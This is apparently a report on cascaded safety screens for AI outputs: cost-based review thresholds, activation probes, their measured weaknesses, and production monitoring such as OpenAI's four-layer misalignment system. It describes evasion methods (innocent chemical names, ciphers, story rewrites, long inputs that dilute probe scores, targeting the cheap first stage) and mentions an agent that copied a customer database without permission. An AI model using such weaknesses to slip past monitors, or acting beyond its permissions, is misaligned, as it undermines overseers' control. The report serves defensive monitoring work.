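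The screen and the review can also rely on evidence that is too different. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* gives the example of two Covid-19 tests. A PCR test detects the virus itself, while an antibody test detects a response that can take weeks to develop, by which time the virus may have gone. An "either positive" rule would benefit from this difference, but a doctor who required both tests to be positive would miss many infections. When a review is used to confirm the screen's flags, the reviewer should ideally recognise the same harmful outputs as the screen but wrongly flag different harmless ones.

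An operator can easily miss mistakes that the screen and the reviewer share. A reviewer who repeats half of the screen's false alarms and makes no others has a false-positive rate of about 1% on the traffic as a whole, so a trial on randomly chosen harmless outputs would show the performance the operator hoped for. To reveal these mistakes, the trial has to use harmless outputs that the screen flagged.

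### Which outputs should go to review?

The running example sends the highest-scoring outputs to review, but many published cascades send the most uncertain ones. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (Liskowski and Schmaus, 2026) describes the usual design and applies it to database queries at the software company Snowflake. A cheap model scores each record, and the system accepts those above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one and sends the rest to an expensive model. Raising the upper threshold improves precision and lowering the lower one improves sensitivity, but either change sends more records to the expensive model.

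*StepShield* (2026) applies the same design to the steps that AI agents take. Fixed pattern-matching rules classify a step when their confidence is at least 0.80 or at most 0.40, and a language model judges the 25.8% of steps in between. The size of that middle group depends on how complicated the harmless steps look and hardly at all on how many agents misbehave. Similarly, doubling the number of harmful outputs in the running example would add only about 80 outputs to the queue.

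Accepting the highest scores without review makes sense when a high score is close to proof of harm, but in the running example a flagged output has on average only a 0.4% chance of being harmful. A probability is most uncertain at 50%, so if the scores are calibrated probabilities and all of them are below 50%, reviewing the highest-scoring outputs is the same as reviewing the most uncertain ones.

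An earlier cascade, by McKenzie and colleagues, measures uncertainty by how close a score is to the median of all scores, which can fail badly when harm is rare. The method works when half the cases are positive, because the median then lies near the boundary between the classes. In the running example, however, the median output is an ordinary harmless one. If the look-alikes score like the other unflagged outputs, the 20,000 outputs nearest the median would contain fewer than one harmful output on average, compared with 80 among the 20,078 highest-scoring.

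*$D^2$-Monitor* (2026), a monitor for diffusion language models, treats cases close to its probe's decision boundary as uncertain and escalates them. This worked better than escalating by entropy or confidence.

*The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation* (Cortes-Gomez, Patiño et al., 2026) proves that when the number of final actions is fixed, costly checks do the most good on cases just below the riskiest. Its examples include cash transfers and the clearing of landmines in Colombia. An agency with money to clear a set number of sites should clear the riskiest without inspecting them, inspect the next band down and ignore the rest. Inspections rarely change the decision to clear the riskiest sites and rarely find a mine at the safest ones.

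In the proof, a wasted action only uses up a place in the budget. When a company blocks a harmless output, it also harms a customer, so it should require a higher probability of harm before it acts without review. The proof also assumes that risks range up to certainty. If even the highest scores indicate only a small risk, the band worth checking may start at the highest score.

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, raise a different objection to routing by uncertainty. An uncertain score shows that the screen may be wrong, but it doesn't show that the reviewer would do better. They define the value of a review as

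value = probability the reviewer gives to the correct answer − probability the screen gives to it

Nobody knows the correct answer when an output arrives, so a second probe, trained on past cases, predicts this value from the model's activations. In one test conversation, a user asked how to damage someone's car and the assistant explained how to puncture a tyre. The safety probe rated the conversation low-stakes with high confidence, so routing by uncertainty did not send it for review. The second probe did send it to the reviewer, a larger language model, which classified it correctly.

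The researchers tested the method on four datasets in which half of the conversations were high-stakes. When it could send 35% of all conversations to a strong reviewer, it was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than a cascade that sent the most uncertain ones. When the reviewer was worse than the probe on average, the method sent only about 35% of conversations, even though its budget allowed 80%. A fixed quota would have required the additional reviews, which would have made the results worse.

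Calibrate-Then-Delegate also chooses its threshold with a statistical guarantee. An operator can cap the share of outputs sent to review, and the method looks for the most accurate threshold within that cap. Or the operator can set a minimum accuracy, and the method looks for the threshold that meets it with the fewest reviews. In both cases, it tests candidate thresholds on separate data and accepts one only if the chance of wrongly approving it is small.

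The test matters because a threshold that just meets a target on past data often misses it on new data. Pona and colleagues set a minimum accuracy of 80% and allowed a 10% chance of falling short. Over 500 random splits of the data, thresholds chosen without the test fell short in 43.6% of trials, and thresholds chosen with it in 5.6%. But the test also raised the share of conversations sent to review from 21% to 45%, and in a third of the trials it approved no threshold.

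When harm is rare, a limit on reviews is a more useful guarantee than one on accuracy. An operator can check the limit by counting how many outputs score above the threshold, without knowing which are harmful. A guarantee of accuracy is worthless when harm is this rare, because a system that flags nothing would meet it. The operator would instead want a guarantee about misses, which requires known harmful outputs. To be 90% confident that a cascade misses no more than 5% of harmful outputs, the operator would need at least 45 known examples, and the cascade would have to catch all of them. Finding 45 by reviewing random outputs would take about 450,000 reviews. The smallest review budget in the experiments, 5% of inputs, is two and a half times as large as the example's queue.

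Both guarantees assume that future traffic resembles the calibration data. *False Floors* (2026), which studies systems that route requests by predicted safety, warns that results can change when traffic changes. It also distinguishes the planned budget from what the system actually spends. Of 13 cascades that beat a simpler alternative with the same planned budget, 6 actually cost more than that alternative.

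### Setting the threshold by cost

A review budget has to come from somewhere, and the sounder way to set it is to compare what a review costs with what it prevents. Let p be the probability that an output is harmful, C the cost of reviewing it, and L the loss that review would avert if the output is harmful. The review costs C whatever the reviewer finds, and on average it averts a loss of p × L. It is worth doing when p × L is greater than C:

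review when p > C / L

Pauker and Kassirer proposed a threshold for deciding on treatment in 1975 and extended it to medical testing in 1980. In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) derive a general formula from the costs of acting and not acting, with and without the disease. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (r + 1), where r is the cost of wrongly failing to act divided by the cost of wrongly acting. For AI outputs, reviewing a harmless one wastes the review cost, C, while failing to review a harmful one loses L but saves C. So r is (L − C) / C, and the threshold reduces to C / L.

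L has to account for the harmful outputs that the reviewer misses. If stopping a harmful output is worth $10,000 and the reviewer recognises 90% of harmful outputs, L is $9,000. It is lower still if the review comes too late to prevent some of the damage.

Suppose each review in the running example costs $1. Reviewing the queue costs $20,078 and finds 72 harmful outputs, or about $279 for each one found. Reviewing the rest costs another $979,922 and finds 18 more, at about $54,000 each. If stopping a harmful output is worth less than $279, reviewing the whole queue costs more than it is worth. The operator should review only the queue if the value is between $279 and $54,000, and everything if it is higher.

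Finding one insulting reply isn't worth $54,000, but finding an unauthorised copy of a customer database might be, and finding detailed help with a weapon almost certainly would be. The operator should first check three things that could change the price. First, the reviewer will wrongly judge about 9,800 of the unflagged harmless outputs to be harmful, and if each mistake costs $10, that adds about $5,400 to the cost of each harmful output found. Second, the reviewer may be worse at recognising look-alikes than other harmful outputs. If the reviewer finds only 10 of the 20, each one costs about $98,000. Third, there may be a cheaper way to find them. With the second signal imagined earlier, which flags half of the look-alikes and 2% of the remaining harmless outputs, the reviewer would find 9 more harmful outputs at about $2,200 each.

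The $279 is an average for the whole queue, so some reviews may not be worth their cost even if the average is acceptable. Suppose the 5,000 highest-scoring outputs in the queue include 60 of the 80 harmful ones. Finding each harmful output in that group costs about $93, while finding each one in the rest of the queue costs about $838. An operator who values a find at $500 should therefore raise the threshold and review only the top 5,000, even though the average is below $500. The threshold should depend on the chance that the lowest-scoring output in the queue is harmful.

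The same reasoning gives the price per find implied by a fixed budget. An operator with enough reviewers for only 5,000 outputs is forgoing further finds that would cost $838 each. If a find is worth more than that, the operator should hire more reviewers.

Some developers avoid weighing missed harmful outputs against extra reviews by choosing the threshold that maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity. This still sets a trade-off between the two, though unintentionally, because it treats a percentage point of each as equally valuable. In the running example, one point of sensitivity is a single harmful output and one point of specificity is 9,999 harmless ones, so this method allows up to 9,999 extra reviews to flag one more harmful output, whether it is an insult or a weapon recipe. In the simulation in *Sequential Clinical Decision Making*, a threshold chosen this way missed 44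 of the 240 patients in danger. Lowering it until the test missed none of them sent 4,252 of the 4,760 other patients for a second assessment.

Harmful outputs also differ in how much damage they do, so the operator should rank outputs by expected loss (p × L) instead of by probability (p) alone. A 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 million loss justifies spending up to $100 on a review, while a 1-in-50 chance of a $20 loss justifies only 40 cents. A screen that reports only the probability of harm, and not the kind, can't rank these two outputs correctly.

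Many operators will find L hard to state. Nixon and colleagues suggest starting with the probability p that an output is harmful and asking how many times worse a miss must be than a false alarm to justify acting. That ratio is (1 − p) / p, which is about 250 for an output in the queue. An operator deciding whether to block every flagged output can therefore ask whether letting one harmful output through is at least 250 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. People may find this easier to answer than a question about dollars.

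### Why blocking, reviewing and logging need different thresholds

Each action needs its own threshold because a mistaken block harms a customer, a mistaken review costs a dollar and a mistaken log entry costs almost nothing. In *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) describe the medical version, in which a doctor does nothing when the probability of disease is low, orders a test when it is intermediate and treats at once when it is high. The test is worth paying for only between the two thresholds, because only there can its result change the decision.

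Suppose that stopping a harmful output is worth $10,000, blocking a harmless one costs $20 and a review still costs $1. Reviewing a harmful output is worth $9,000 on average. Reviewing a harmless one costs $1.20, because the reviewer has a 1% chance of wrongly blocking it. Review is therefore worthwhile when the probability of harm is above about 1.20 / 9,000, or 1 in 7,500.

Blocking without review stops the 10% of harmful outputs that the reviewer would have cleared. For a harmful output, this saves $1,000 on average, plus $1 for the review. For a harmless output, it costs $18.80 more than reviewing would. So blocking without review is better only when the probability that the output is harmful is above 18.80 / (18.80 + 1,001), or about 1.8%.

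| Outputs | Probability of harm | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 1 in 49,000 | Release and log |
| Flagged, not yet reviewed | 1 in 251 | Review |
| Flagged and confirmed | 26% | Block |

The operator should block the confirmed outputs even though almost three quarters of them are harmless, because the 200 mistaken blocks cost $4,000 and the 72 correct ones are worth $720,000. Suspending the customer's account requires more evidence. If wrongly suspending someone costs $5,000 and rightly suspending someone is worth $10,000, the threshold is 5,000 / 15,000, or 33%, and only about 26% of the confirmed outputs are harmful.

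An agent's command may do its damage within a second, before anyone could review it. The operator then has to either block or release it, and blocking is better if the chance of harm is above 20 / 10,020, or 0.2%. A flagged output has a 0.4% chance of being harmful, so blocking every flagged output is better than releasing them all, even though 250 of every 251 blocks are mistakes. If a mistaken block costs $50 instead of $20, the threshold rises to 0.5% and the operator should release flagged outputs. Holding flagged commands until someone has reviewed them avoids this choice but delays 19,998 harmless outputs.

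Operators who choose these thresholds by intuition may set them far too high. De Rooij and colleagues report that the calculated treatment threshold for one form of tuberculosis is 2% to 3%, while most doctors said they wouldn't treat below 20% to 50%. Regret may explain part of the gap, since people often feel worse about harm they cause than about harm they allow.

Logging has by far the lowest threshold. If storing a record costs a hundredth of a cent and having it saves $100 on average when the output turns out to be harmful, logging is worthwhile above a probability of one in a million. Even unflagged outputs have about a 20 in a million chance of being harmful, so they are worth logging too. Privacy may be a reason to keep less or delete records sooner, and the operator should weigh it alongside the storage cost.

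## How well do cheap screens perform in experiments?

Activation probes use the least compute of the screens that researchers have tested in any depth. In most experiments, they catch openly harmful requests about as well as a small or medium-sized language model, with a tiny fraction of the compute. They do much worse when harmless requests resemble harmful ones or when an attacker disguises a harmful request, and only some of the experiments include such cases.

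### How a probe works and why it is cheap

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of several thousand numbers for every token, and these numbers are its activations. The simplest probe, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1:

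score = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + b)

The x's are activations, the w's are weights, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

To train a probe, a developer runs texts already labelled harmful or harmless through the language model and records the activations. An algorithm then adjusts the probe's weights, leaving the language model unchanged, until the harmful texts score high and the harmless ones score low. For *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write the training texts. The first texts relied too heavily on particular words, so the researchers used GPT-4o to generate varied situations before writing any requests, and they removed examples dominated by giveaway words such as "minor" or "trivial".

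Labels usually apply to a whole conversation, which is awkward for a probe that has to score each token as the model writes it. Suppose two replies open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to explain how to make a weapon. Ordinary training pushes the score for the shared paragraph towards 0.5. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, avoid this by weighting each token in training according to the probe's own output:

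weight of token t = exp(zₜ) / sum of exp(z) over all tokens

Here z is the probe's total before the logistic function, averaged over the latest 16 tokens. Tokens that look harmless get almost no weight, so the probe can give the shared paragraph a low score with almost no penalty. A confident false alarm is penalized heavily because it gets a large weight. The averaging keeps a single odd token from setting off an alarm.

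Because a probe reuses activations that the language model has already computed, it adds only one multiplication and one addition for each activation it uses. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues put this at about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. But a probe needs this little computation only when the activations are already available. An operator that buys replies from another company's model usually can't see that model's activations, and would have to run its own model on the text to get any.

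### How much do probes catch?

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probe on activations from one layer of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to find high-stakes interactions. These are conversations, such as requests for medical or investment advice, in which a model's output could have serious consequences. They tested the probe on about 6,500 examples from six other collections, including medical notes, mental health posts and prompts people had written to provoke bad behaviour. Half the examples were high-stakes.

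At a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best language model tested caught 55%. The researchers estimate that the probe takes about a million times less compute to run than monitors with similar performance. The probe's likelihood ratio is 43 (43% divided by 1%), slightly better than the 40 of the screen in the running example. If a probe did this well on that service's traffic, about 1 flagged output in 234 would be harmful, but it would catch only 43 of the 100 harmful outputs, compared with 80 for the example's screen.

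The researchers suggest using the probe as a first filter with a false-positive rate of 20% to 40%, where it catches far more than at lower rates. That works only if the second stage is cheap enough to run on a fifth or more of all traffic.

Retraining the probe on as few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting improved it noticeably, and with more examples it outperformed the best prompted language model. However, half of those examples were high-stakes, and where harm is as rare as in the running example, even 16 harmful outputs would take a long time to collect.

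Probes have done better on narrower targets. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained at Google DeepMind to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe selected for further study caught 91.4% of short attack prompts and flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to classify the same prompts, caught the same share of attacks and flagged 0.3% of ordinary prompts, but cost more than 10,000 times as much.

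Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested a probe on about 7,000 conversations in which red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set the threshold so that the probe would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot use. About 1.4% of the attacks then succeeded, nearly as few as with a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. An attack may also fail because the model's answer is too poor to be dangerous, so the probe's sensitivity isn't necessarily 98.6%.

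The large difference between 43% and these later figures is probably due more to the targets than to the probes. "High-stakes" is a vague category that human annotators also disagreed about, while the attack prompts concerned a single field. The later probes also had more relevant training data.

### Why long inputs defeat some probes

A probe gives each token a score, but an operator needs one score for the whole text. Averaging the token scores is the obvious method, but it can miss harm confined to a few tokens. If four harmful tokens score 1 in a text of 10,000 tokens and the rest score 0, the average is 0.0004, which is too low for any usable threshold to flag the text.

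Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, studied this problem at Anthropic in 2025. They trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which asked for help with biological weapons, and tested them on about 6,500 harmful prompts along with harmless ones. Their remedy was a moving average in which the latest token always counts for half:

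moving average at token t = 0.5 × score of token t + 0.5 × moving average at token t − 1

The probe's final score is the highest value the moving average reaches. In the example above, the four harmful tokens raise the average to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.94, however long the rest of the text is. The probe that used a plain average did worse than the smallest separate classifier in the study, which used 0.6% as much compute as the model it guarded. The moving-average probe ranked between classifiers that used 2% and 9% as much.

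Taking the highest value creates the opposite problem, because a longer text is more likely to contain a harmless stretch that scores high by chance. Kramár and colleagues tested this with inputs averaging more than 900,000 tokens, which they made by placing short requests before, after or among large amounts of code. They had trained most of the probes only on short prompts.

| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
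|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention (learned weights) | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Moving average, highest value | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Weighted average in 10-token windows, highest value (the selected probe) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily, but when a million tokens share the weight, a short harmful passage still gets too little to be detected. The probe missed only 10% of short attacks, so a developer who tested it only on short prompts would not have noticed the problem. Training it on long inputs solved the problem but made training 22 times as expensive. The moving average, which had worked well at Anthropic, caught nearly all the long attacks but flagged more than a tenth of the harmless inputs. It also flagged 75% of a set of harmless conversations about computer security.

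### What does a second stage add?

All of these studies also tested passing some cases from the probe to a stronger classifier. McKenzie and colleagues sent the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain to a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model and averaged the two scores. This combination ranked cases as well as the larger model did when run on every case. No combination beat the strongest monitor, Llama-3.3-70B with a suitable prompt, but some came close with much less compute.

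For the first stage, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also tried retraining a copy of the guarded model's last layer to classify text as harmful or not, reusing what the earlier layers had already computed. This performed about as well as a separate classifier that uses 25% as much compute as the guarded model. Using either the retrained layer or the moving-average probe as the first stage, and the largest classifier as the second, reduced computation more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance.

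The exact compute saving is uncertain because Anthropic kept the model's design confidential and the study gives only illustrative compute figures for the probe and the retrained layer. The red-teamers whose prompts appear in the test were attacking other systems and didn't know about these detectors. An attacker who knew about them could focus on evading the first stage, since the stronger classifier checks only the prompts that the first stage flags.

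Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested later designs against people trying to beat them. They started from the system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output, both trained on synthetic data. Attackers got around it by telling the model to give chemicals innocent names, so that the reply made no sense without the request. The researchers then built a classifier that reads the request and reply together. Because this took a lot of compute, they put a smaller classifier in front of it, and finally replaced the smaller classifier with a probe.

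| System | Relative cost | Attack attempts | Serious weaknesses found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

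An attack counted as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, its probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage.

The cost saving is much better established than the gain in security. If attackers found serious weaknesses in the cheaper system at the same rate as in the original, 198,000 attempts would turn up about four on average, with about a one in nine chance of turning up one or none. The questions and the payments to attackers also changed between rounds. Still, there is no sign that the cheaper system was easier to break.

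The combination worked partly because the probe and the classifier made different mistakes. Their scores on the attacks were less closely correlated than those of two classifiers, and averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku-based classifier's stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores, even though the probe used almost no compute. In Karne's experiments with politely worded requests, however, combining screens hardly helped. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the kind of attack, and an operator would have to measure it.

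The Gemini cascade sent the 8% of prompts with intermediate scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. One version beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, but the margins of error were wide enough that the ranking could be due to chance.

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built the second stage into the probe itself. Their truncated polynomial classifier begins as a linear probe. If the score is neither clearly high nor clearly low, it adds terms for products of two activations, then three, and so on up to five:

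total = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + ...

The polynomial terms multiply activations together, which lets the probe respond to combinations of activations that mean little separately. The researchers trained the terms one degree at a time and froze the earlier ones, so the probe still works if it stops after any degree. Stopping early gave results close to the full polynomial's and took little more computation than a linear probe.

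The improvement in detection was small. On WildGuardMix, which includes many deliberately deceptive prompts, the full polynomial reached an F1 of 88.9 on Google's Gemma 3 27B, and the linear probe reached 88.0. Both had scored about 98 on examples held back from the training collection. Moving to the separate test set lowered F1 by more than ten times as much as the extra terms raised it, which suggests that better training data would help more than a more complex probe.

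### A cascade that gained almost nothing

*CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes a small cybersecurity model that can judge a request in two ways. Like a probe, the faster method turns the model's final activations into a score, which takes about 8 milliseconds. In the slower method, the model writes out a verdict. The test used 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection of deceptive prompts.

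| Method | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Quick score, threshold 0.3 | 88.9% | 6.7% |
| Quick score, threshold 0.2 | 95.5% | 16.2% |
| Cascade | 94.4% | 14.8% |
| Generated verdict on every request | 96.6% | 14.3% |

Compared with the first row, the cascade caught more harmful requests and raised twice as many false alarms because it used a lower threshold. It directly flagged requests scoring between 0.2 and 0.3 or above 0.7, and generated a verdict for those between 0.3 and 0.7. The second stage could only clear requests that a threshold of 0.2 would have flagged, so the second row is the fair comparison. Escalation slightly reduced both detections and false alarms. It cleared about 22 of the 2,000 harmful requests and about 3 of the 210 harmless ones, which required the model to generate verdicts for about a third of all requests.

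An operator could have got nearly the same result by setting the quick score's threshold just above 0.2. Both stages used the same model and the same text, which may be why the second added so little. Mayoral-Vilches found that cascades of this kind help when the two modes are about equally good and make different mistakes. When one mode is simply better, the cascade's performance usually falls between theirs.

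### Why AUROC says little about rare harm

Many of these studies report AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, which equals a screen's sensitivity averaged over every false-positive rate from 0% to 100%. Rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of that average. Suppose one screen catches 90% of harmful outputs at every false-positive rate below 1%, a second catches none at those rates, and the two perform identically from 1% upwards. Their AUROCs differ by only 0.009. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, or about 1,000 false alarms in the running example, the first screen would find 90 harmful outputs and the second would find none.

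This is how McKenzie and colleagues' probe could miss more than half of the high-stakes cases at a false-positive rate of 1%, despite an average AUROC above 0.91. A system that refuses requests without human review needs a false-positive rate far below 1%. Anthropic's final system refused 0.05% of traffic, which would be 500 of the million outputs in the running example.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve with false-positive rates on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%. The range from 0.1% to 1% then counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. They preferred this measure because they found sensitivity at a single false-positive rate too noisy to compare classifiers reliably.

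An F1 score doesn't show this information either. In a test set that is half harmful, an F1 of 88.9 could come from a screen that catches 80% of harmful requests with no false alarms, or from one that catches 95% but flags 19% of harmless requests. The first might be useful for rare harm, but the second would produce too many false alarms for reviewers to handle.

A screen can have a nearly perfect AUROC and still miss most attacks at its chosen threshold. Mayoral-Vilches also tested the quick score on 165 attacks hidden in material that an agent retrieves, such as web pages and emails, and on 70 harmless controls. The AUROC was 0.998, so almost every attack scored higher than almost every control. But at the threshold of 0.5 fixed beforehand, the screen caught only 21 attacks, or 12.7%. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 caught 88 without flagging any controls, but choosing 0.2 in advance would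 have required labelled examples of this kind.

Small test sets also can't establish very low false-positive rates. When a screen flags none of 70 harmless cases, the true rate could still be about 4%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs to test about 3,000 harmless cases and get no false alarms.

### Do the test sets contain look-alikes?

Diagnostic tests in medicine have had a similar problem. In 1978 the physicians David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein asked why so many of these tests had seemed excellent when new and later disappointed. One cause was that researchers had tried the tests on an unrepresentative range, or spectrum, of patients. Distinguishing people with advanced disease from healthy volunteers is easier than distinguishing early disease from other illnesses with similar symptoms, which is what a test has to do in a clinic. One of Ransohoff and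 Feinstein's examples was a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that doctors had hoped would reveal bowel cancer.

The resulting error is now called spectrum bias. It occurs when the test cases are easier than those met in use, or otherwise different in kind, which makes the accuracy figures misleading. If an AI screen's harmless test cases are all ordinary, the measured false-positive rate will understate how often the screen flags people who ask legitimate questions about dangerous subjects. If the harmful ones are all blatant, the measured sensitivity will overstate how well it catches disguised requests.

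Kramár and colleagues measured the first effect directly. Besides ordinary prompts, they collected harmless security questions that look like attacks, such as a request to explain how hackers exploited a known flaw in a past breach.

| Classifier | Short attacks caught | Ordinary prompts flagged | Harmless security prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 91.4% | 0.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 88.6% | 0.7% | 25.5% |
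| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.4% | 0.3% | 14.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% | 0.2% | 6.7% |

The selected probe's likelihood ratio is about 131 against ordinary prompts but only 14 against harmless security prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratio falls from 305 to 6.5, so the more expensive classifier looks better on ordinary prompts and worse on harmless security prompts. The probe does worse on security prompts partly because the researchers, when setting its threshold, counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as 25 times as bad as one on a security prompt. They considered occasional mistakes about security questions acceptable.

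This matters more to an operator if such questions are common. Suppose answers to them make up 1% of the harmless outputs in the running example. The probe would flag about 670 of these answers and 6,900 of the other harmless outputs, so they would account for 9% of its false alarms. With Flash, they would account for about a third. The total number of reviews would hardly change with the probe, but a security professional would be flagged almost ten times as often as other users.

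The same study also includes tests in which the harmful cases are hard to detect. In one, a conversation begins innocently and becomes malicious over several turns. The selected probe missed 26% of these and flagged 11.5% of similar conversations that stayed harmless, for a likelihood ratio of 6.4. The published rates are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests there were only 61 harmless conversations, so the true false-positive rate could plausibly be from 5% to 22%. In another test, a language model rewrote attack prompts as stories. The selected probe missed 42% of them, and Flash missed 21%.

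The other experiments cover the hard cases less completely.

| Experiment | Are the harmful cases disguised? | Do harmless cases look harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | Mostly not | Mostly not |
| Cunningham, Peng and colleagues | Yes, with ciphers and other tricks | Some, mostly on other subjects |
| Cunningham, Wei and colleagues | Yes, by red-teamers | Not in the set used for the threshold |
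| Oldfield, Torr and colleagues | Many | Not reported separately |
| Mayoral-Vilches, WildJailbreak test | Yes | Yes, all of them |

McKenzie and colleagues deliberately removed hard cases. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each example from 1 to 10, and they discarded those it rated from 4 to 7 or was unsure about. This made the labels more reliable, but it makes the 43% sensitivity weak evidence of how the probe performs on borderline cases. When they tested the probe on roughly 100 difficult prompts written by hand, it rated a question about leaving through an emergency exit as high-stakes, apparently because of the word "emergency". It could also miss prompts advocating "responsible money laundering".

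The results of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues are strong evidence about disguised attacks but weak evidence about legitimate specialists. WildChat contains few of the scientific questions that resemble requests for weapons, so biologists could be refused often even if the refusal rate across all traffic is low. Their probe did flag harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

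In the WildJailbreak test, by contrast, all 210 harmless requests were written to look harmful. A service with mostly ordinary traffic should therefore expect a false-positive rate lower than the test's 6.7%.

Tests with closely matched cases give the least encouraging results. Probes had a likelihood ratio of at most 1.5 on Schwarz's same-topic pairs of requests, described earlier. *StepShield* provides a similar test for agents, with recordings of an agent doing a task faithfully and of an agent doing the same task but breaking the rules at a known step. A screen with 847 pattern-matching rules flagged 86% of the rule-breaking runs, but more than three quarters of its alerts came before the agent had broken any rules. Most alerts were triggered by harmless code that happened to match the screen's patterns. Of the runs it flagged, only 23% had an alert within three steps after the violation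 began, about the same as for alerts placed at random.

None of these tests includes the hardest look-alikes, such as identical replies about a toxin to a student and a poisoner. A test case is labelled harmful because an expert or a language model judged it so from the recorded text, or because its writer made it harmful. If the text doesn't show whether a case is harmful, the case either gets an arbitrary label or, as in the study of high-stakes conversations, is discarded. These tests therefore measure sensitivity only to harm that a careful reader could have recognised, and an operator can't assume the same sensitivity to harm that the text doesn't reveal.

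## What do screening systems in use show?

Companies that screen real traffic have published more about how their systems work than about how much harm the systems miss. Their reports show that a cascade is affordable on very large amounts of traffic and that some of these systems have caught real incidents. But OpenAI hasn't published detection rates for its main monitoring system, and Anthropic's figures for a newer method measure how often one model agrees with another rather than how much harm the method catches.

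### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes the company's current design. The system checks for misconduct by OpenAI's own models, such as deceiving people, acting without permission or manipulating an evaluation. It has four layers. The table is based on Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*.

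| Layer | What examines the case | Evidence it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes | The model's internal activity |
| 1 | A reviewing model | The agent's recent conversation, its reasoning and its use of tools |
| 2 | An investigating agent | The agent's whole history, and tests that the investigator runs in an isolated environment |
| 3 | An automated investigation, for sensitive work only | Network logs and other records from outside the conversation |

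OpenAI sets the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts the extra false alarms. Layer 2 has two investigators. One looks for security incidents that may need someone to step in, and the other looks for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger. In layer 3, the security investigator decides whether to alert a person.

Each layer uses evidence that the one below it lacks, so the layers are less likely to repeat each other's mistakes. In the case of the agent that copied a customer database, the reviewing model could check the recent instructions, the investigating agent could search earlier sessions for the engineer's permission, and the network logs could show where the data went.

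OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct, so it also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag. In the running example, that would add about 49,000 outputs to the 20,078 flagged ones, and on average one of the added outputs would be harmful. Because of this sample, the reviewing model receives at least 5% of all traffic, so the probes can't reduce its work by more than a factor of 20.

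Two kinds of work skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model: reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on the most advanced models, and employees' use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. NDTV Profit attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes. That could mean either that the probes would flag so much of this traffic that using them would save little, or that OpenAI wants to keep the probes themselves away from this work. Either way, a low probe score can't keep a harmful action in this traffic from being reviewed.

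The reviewing model checks this traffic at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space in its context window, which limits how much text it can take in at once. OpenAI is moving towards checking at least every 30 minutes, because an agent can do a lot of damage in one long turn.

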